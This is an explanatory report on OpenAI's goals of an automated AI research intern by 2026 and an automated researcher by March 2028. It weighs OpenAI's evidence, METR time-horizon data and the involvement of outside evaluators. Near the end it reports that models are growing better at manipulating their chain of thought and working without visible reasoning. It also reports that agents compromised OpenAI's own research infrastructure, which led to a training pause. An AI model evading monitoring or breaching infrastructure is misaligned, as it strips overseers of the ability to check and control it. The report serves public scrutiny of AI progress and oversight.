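Separately, Altman thought it plausible that models would begin to make small scientific discoveries in 2026 and "medium or maybe even larger" ones by 2028. By 6 November OpenAI expected "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" about more significant ones in 2028 and beyond, though it said it could be wrong. The proofs of autumn 2026 showed that these forecasts were much too cautious about mathematics.

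During the questions, an anonymous viewer asked Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, "When will AGI happen?" He replied that people would look back on these years as the transition period when it happened. He listed milestones that had once seemed like steps towards AGI, such as computers winning at chess and then Go, using natural language and solving maths problems, and said the gaps between them were shrinking. He described intelligence as a curve, perhaps in many dimensions, on which AI had already passed people in some respects. This was a more careful description than Altman's single "exponential" in August.

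Altman repeated his August complaint about the term AGI, calling it "hugely overloaded", but this time he proposed a replacement. He thought it much more useful to set the goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means" than to look for a definition of AGI that satisfied everyone. This goal is an improvement because it has a date and concerns work that OpenAI can observe in its own offices. But he didn't go on to define such a researcher, and what counts as one is almost as open to argument as what counts as AGI.

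### The restructuring and the $1.4 trillion

OpenAI completed its corporate restructuring on the day of the livestream. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, and Microsoft got a 27% stake worth about $135 billion. According to Fortune (2025), the deal also lifted long-standing restrictions on raising capital. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's board chair, Taylor (2025), wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

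OpenAI needed a great deal of capital, and its planned spending would be much easier to justify if automated researchers were two and a half years away. Altman put its commitments at a little over 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, costing about $1.4 trillion over many years. He said revenue would eventually have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and that a stock market listing was the most likely path. He also hoped to build a gigawatt of capacity every week at $20 billion each, or about $1 trillion a year.

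Altman said he published the goals because their potential impact was extraordinary and the public had an interest in knowing about them. Some evidence supports this. A pure sales pitch would probably not have included the goals OpenAI had missed, or Pachocki's admission that getting AI to care about the right things was "definitely not solved yet". Inventing a target only 11 months away would also have been risky. And Altman had been talking this way before the restructuring closed. On 17 October, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he said that AI could be running 85% of a division of OpenAI within "some small single-digit number of years".

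The goals were probably real, then, and the commercial motive helps explain why OpenAI announced them that day. That motive is also a reason to discount the dates somewhat, because a company with $1.4 trillion of commitments has an incentive to choose dates from the early end of what its researchers think possible.

### Reactions and independent forecasts

Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information asked the next day how realistic the 2028 date was. She called an automated AI researcher the "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI, and thought it partly explained why OpenAI had focused so much on coding, which could help models solve maths problems and run experiments. But she described the dates as a "very specific prediction", treating goals as forecasts. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* stayed closer to what Pachocki had said, using verbs like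 "plans" and "aims". Some people worried about AI risk gave OpenAI credit for sharing its plans, while others hoped it would fail.

METR's late-2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max provides an independent comparison for the first target. METR extrapolated its trend aggressively and got an upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. A steady climb from 5 hours to 24 would pass 11 hours in mid-April, near the top of METR's range. METR also thought AI was unlikely to make AI researchers ten times faster within six months, partly because reviewing and correcting AI-written code in detail probably takes over a tenth of the time needed to write it. That view doesn't conflict with the intern target, since a 20% speed-up could reasonably count as "meaningful".

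Outside forecasts were less favourable to OpenAI's March 2028 target. In January 2026 METR stood by an extrapolation of its long-run trend in which AI reaches a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, in 2030. If the horizon instead doubled every 4.9 months, AI would reach that point in November 2027, at least two years earlier. METR also discussed a timelines model from AI Futures, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027". Changing one parameter in that model, which controls whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier than the last, moves the arrival of a fully automated coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050. OpenAI's date was at the early end of that range, and its target was harder than automating coding, because a researcher also has to decide what is worth coding.

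## How OpenAI judged the 2026 target met, and where the 2028 target stands

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, "according to our measurements", it had an automated AI research intern, and that it was making "strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman and Pachocki had left both targets vague in October 2025. OpenAI added details over the following year and changed them during that time.

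### How the definitions developed

Pachocki distinguished the two systems most clearly in a spring 2026 podcast interview, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. The difference was how long the system could work by itself and how specific its task had to be. An intern could test a particular idea for improving a model, or follow an instruction like "Run this evaluation differently". He didn't expect any system that year to be able to carry out an instruction like "Go solve alignment". Anyone building something larger would still have to supervise the system, because they would need an overall vision of which pieces fit together. He thought OpenAI was on track, mainly because it already used its coding agent, Codex, for most of its coding.

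Accounts of the 2028 system varied more. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Arnett, 2026) described a system of many agents that could tackle problems too large for people. In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) was much more modest, stating an "internal belief" that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing "a significant fraction of our research" alongside OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI could achieve that with a very large number of good AI interns, without building a system that delivers a whole project.

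The September announcement defined the intern and briefly described the researcher. The table compares that definition and description with what Pachocki and Altman said in October 2025.

| | October 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the intern does | Meaningfully accelerates OpenAI's researchers | Carries out well-defined research tasks |
| Who directs the intern | Not stated, but "intern" implies a supervisor | People |
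| Length of the intern's tasks | Not stated | Includes some that take a skilled researcher a few days |
| Intern's computing power | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs | Not stated |
| What the researcher does | Delivers larger research projects | Furthers progress on deep learning and alignment |
| Researcher's independence | Autonomous, "fully automated" | Works under human supervision |

The biggest change to the definition of the intern is that it now requires the system to be able to do certain tasks, rather than to speed people up. A system could carry out well-defined tasks without speeding anyone up, if directing it and checking its work took as long as it saved. OpenAI did address acceleration in September, but it relied on an impression that "many of us have internally" and found its data consistent with that impression. The new definition is stricter in that it specifies tasks that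 take a few days. But it requires only that the system "can" do them and sets no success rate, so an intern that usually fails might qualify.

How hard the 2028 researcher target is now depends largely on what "supervision" means. If it means that someone watches the system and can stop it, the system could still deliver projects autonomously. If it means that someone regularly corrects its course, the target has become considerably easier. Fortune (2026) wrote that the system would be able to set its own research questions, which OpenAI's September description does not promise.

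### The evidence for the intern

OpenAI's evidence is mostly about how much its research staff use agents. At the start of 2026, the median researcher used coding agents modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher used over $600 worth a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI calculated these figures at the prices it charges outside developers, so they aren't its actual costs. Willison (2026) noticed that the figures climbed steeply from late July and guessed that researchers had been given early access to GPT-6 Astra. If so, some of the increase may come from the new model having a different price, not from researchers delegating more.

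In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI pointed out that its computing power had grown significantly too. AI experiments need a lot of chips, so it's unclear how much of the increase is due to agents.

The drop in researchers' requests for help is less dramatic evidence but more convincing, because nobody had a reason to exaggerate it. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical support in one of OpenAI's main internal help channels, and as far as OpenAI could tell, they hadn't moved to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Presumably, agents were solving the problems that researchers used to take to colleagues.

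OpenAI also tried to measure whether agents succeed by having an AI classifier read the records of their work, judge the outcome and estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. The analysis leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably skews it towards work that is easy to check. The frequent human interventions in 4–8 hour tasks are compatible with an intern "under human direction". More seriously, OpenAI's written account gives no success rate for tasks that take a few days, the most demanding part of its own definition.

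The evidence is much less relevant to the 2028 target. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a classification of AI research work from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. The classification runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing experiments, to communicating the results. Agents' output grew in every category between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the output.

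That fraction probably understates how much agents contribute to planning, since a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence and the project's code takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI said directly that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. In spring, Pachocki had credited internal models with some "minor but impactful ideas", and said this contribution was very small compared with what he expected.

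### What 3.1 agent-workdays means

The most widely quoted figure was that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this is

$$3.1 \times 8 = 24.8 \text{ agent-hours}$$

per human workday, or roughly one agent running round the clock for each researcher. If all the agents ran during office hours, each researcher would have about three going at once. Over a five-day working week the total is 124 agent-hours. A week has 168 hours, so on average about three-quarters of an agent is running per researcher at any moment, nights and weekends included.

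Before June, agents' total running time was below total human labour, so the ratio more than tripled in under three months. Use is very uneven, with the 90th-percentile researcher spending nearly 12 times as much as the median one. If running time follows spending, most researchers have well under 3.1 agent-workdays and a minority have far more. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

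Some coverage treated agents' running time as work done. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* called it "work hours", which suggests that an agent's hour is equivalent to a person's. Popular AI (2026) explained in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that the figure doesn't mean research is going three times faster, because it doesn't count discoveries, successful experiments or improvements to models. An agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that spends all night fixing a serious bug. If a researcher sets five agents on the same problem and keeps only the best answer, the total includes five times as much running time for that one answer.

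The figure could also understate the agents' contribution, since an agent can write code much faster than a person and an hour of its time may be worth several hours of a person's. It is good evidence that researchers find agents worth running, but OpenAI expected the overall pace of research to lag behind these measures.

### Did OpenAI mark its own work?

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and judged whether it had met the goal. It also noted how much the definition depends on its qualifiers: the tasks are well-defined, a person is steering, and the work takes days rather than months.

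There are some good replies to this. Pachocki had already described the intern in spring as needing specific tasks and supervision, so OpenAI didn't invent the qualifiers in September to fit the results. OpenAI also published a short account of its methods, in which it disclosed that its usage data covers most but not all agents, that its charts of success exclude small samples, and that figures such as lines of code are hard to relate to research progress. It called the work preliminary and argued that the law should require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

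These disclosures make the numbers easier to interpret, but outsiders still can't reproduce them. More importantly, OpenAI never said what result would count as missing the target. It didn't set a minimum success rate, a maximum number of interventions or a required speed-up. The objection is therefore right about OpenAI's verdict that it met the target, though there's little reason to think OpenAI made up or distorted the data.

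### What the November data added

OpenAI was more forthcoming about its agents' failures on 18 November, in an update called *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of tasks in the 2–4 hour range without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models.

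Two days later, METR released results by Kinniment and colleagues, who found that the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours, at a 50% success rate, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, rounded this to about a working week, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days. METR's finding is the best outside support for OpenAI's claim, because three and a half working days is a reasonable reading of "a few days".

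METR's figure is 27 hours, while OpenAI's agents complete slightly under half of the tasks that take about three hours. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas real research tasks come with unclear instructions and a large, messy body of existing code. OpenAI's measure is also harsh in some ways, because a researcher may step in after changing their mind about what they want, and some real tasks turn out to be impossible for anyone, which is one of the critiques that Naam addresses.

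The difference is even larger if the work has to be reliable. Naam's ratios imply that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success is only about 12 minutes. An intern like this is useful to someone who checks on it often, which is enough to meet OpenAI's definition. OpenAI's claim to have met the 2026 target is credible under the September definition. Under the October 2025 wording, the claim is likely true but unproven, because OpenAI hasn't shown how much faster its researchers work.

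METR's other findings are more relevant to 2028, because an automated researcher needs good judgment on hard-to-score work much more than an intern does. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best when a computer can check the answer. It's harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where it may take months to see whether the choice was right. METR did find models improving on hard-to-score tasks, so this weakness isn't necessarily permanent.

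### Could outside evaluators check the 2028 claim?

Outside evaluators will also have access to the evidence when OpenAI judges the 2028 target. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

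METR had just finished a similar exercise at Anthropic, which gave it data on training, computing power and unreleased models' benchmark scores, and let it interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). This estimate comes much closer than agent-workdays to measuring whether AI is accelerating research.

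The public can't check most of the reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was at least free to report this and to say which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence.

Evaluators with similar access at OpenAI could probably establish whether a system had delivered a large project, how often people had stepped in, and how many other projects had failed. This would be a big improvement on September. But they could say whether OpenAI had met its target only if OpenAI first defined the target, preferably well before March 2028, and if the agreed scope covered the question.

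### "An Alien Mind" and the training pause

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published the same day as OpenAI's announcement, Pachocki (2026) wrote that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". He thought the systems of the next few years would probably bring capability jumps at least as large as recent ones and would increasingly drive their own development. He listed building an automated researcher among OpenAI's top priorities but gave no date for it.

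Most of the essay is about why going that fast would be dangerous. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out while working on a problem. Pachocki reported that this is becoming less reliable because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He therefore expected progress to be increasingly limited by how confident people are in their monitoring. He believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs shared safety standards.

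These views are compatible, because one is a forecast of what is technically possible and the other is about what labs ought to do, but they are harder to reconcile as a plan. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. A company worried about falling behind will find it hard to slow down alone. His answer was outside enforcement by auditors, governments or international bodies. He also argued for continuing, because defending against other people's dangerous AI will require powerful, aligned systems.

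OpenAI had already once paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, after the Hugging Face break-in and the discovery on 20 July that agents had compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Safety problems can therefore delay the schedule. But two weeks is short compared with the 18 months that remained in September before the 2028 target, and when OpenAI restricted work on Astra-class models in August, about 85% of the computing power this freed went to other models.

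### The March 2028 target in December 2026

OpenAI doesn't appear to have moved the March 2028 date since reaffirming it in September. Whether it looks realistic depends heavily on which measure of progress one uses. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months holds for the 16 months from November 2026, its figure of 27 hours becomes

$$27 \cdot 2^{16/3.6} \approx 590 \text{ working hours,}$$

or about three and a half months of full-time work, which would cover many research projects. Starting instead from the three hours or so that OpenAI's agents manage unaided about half the time, the same growth gives only 65 hours, or eight working days. Even that may be generous, because Naam found that between June and October OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's data would predict.

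Other forecasters now think OpenAI's date is too late. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team without AI. This is a higher bar than OpenAI's, and as recently as August the forecaster among them who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds because of METR's work at Anthropic, from which they infer that AI is speeding up progress there by a factor of about 1.7. Their forecast is therefore sensitive to an estimate that has a wide range and concerns Anthropic rather than OpenAI, and the best evidence for that estimate is secret.

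Naam's evidence is compatible with that of the AI Futures forecasters, though they seem to disagree completely. Agents that often fail when left alone can still greatly speed up a lab whose researchers are good at steering them. If this continues, OpenAI could comfortably meet the June 2026 version of its goal, in which AI does a significant fraction of the research alongside people. The October 2025 version required a system that delivers larger projects autonomously, so the failure rates inside OpenAI are a better guide to it than the speed-up at Anthropic. On current evidence, OpenAI is likely to meet the weaker 2026 version by March 2028. Meeting the 2025 version by then is possible, but agents would need to be much more reliable and have much better judgment than they did in November.
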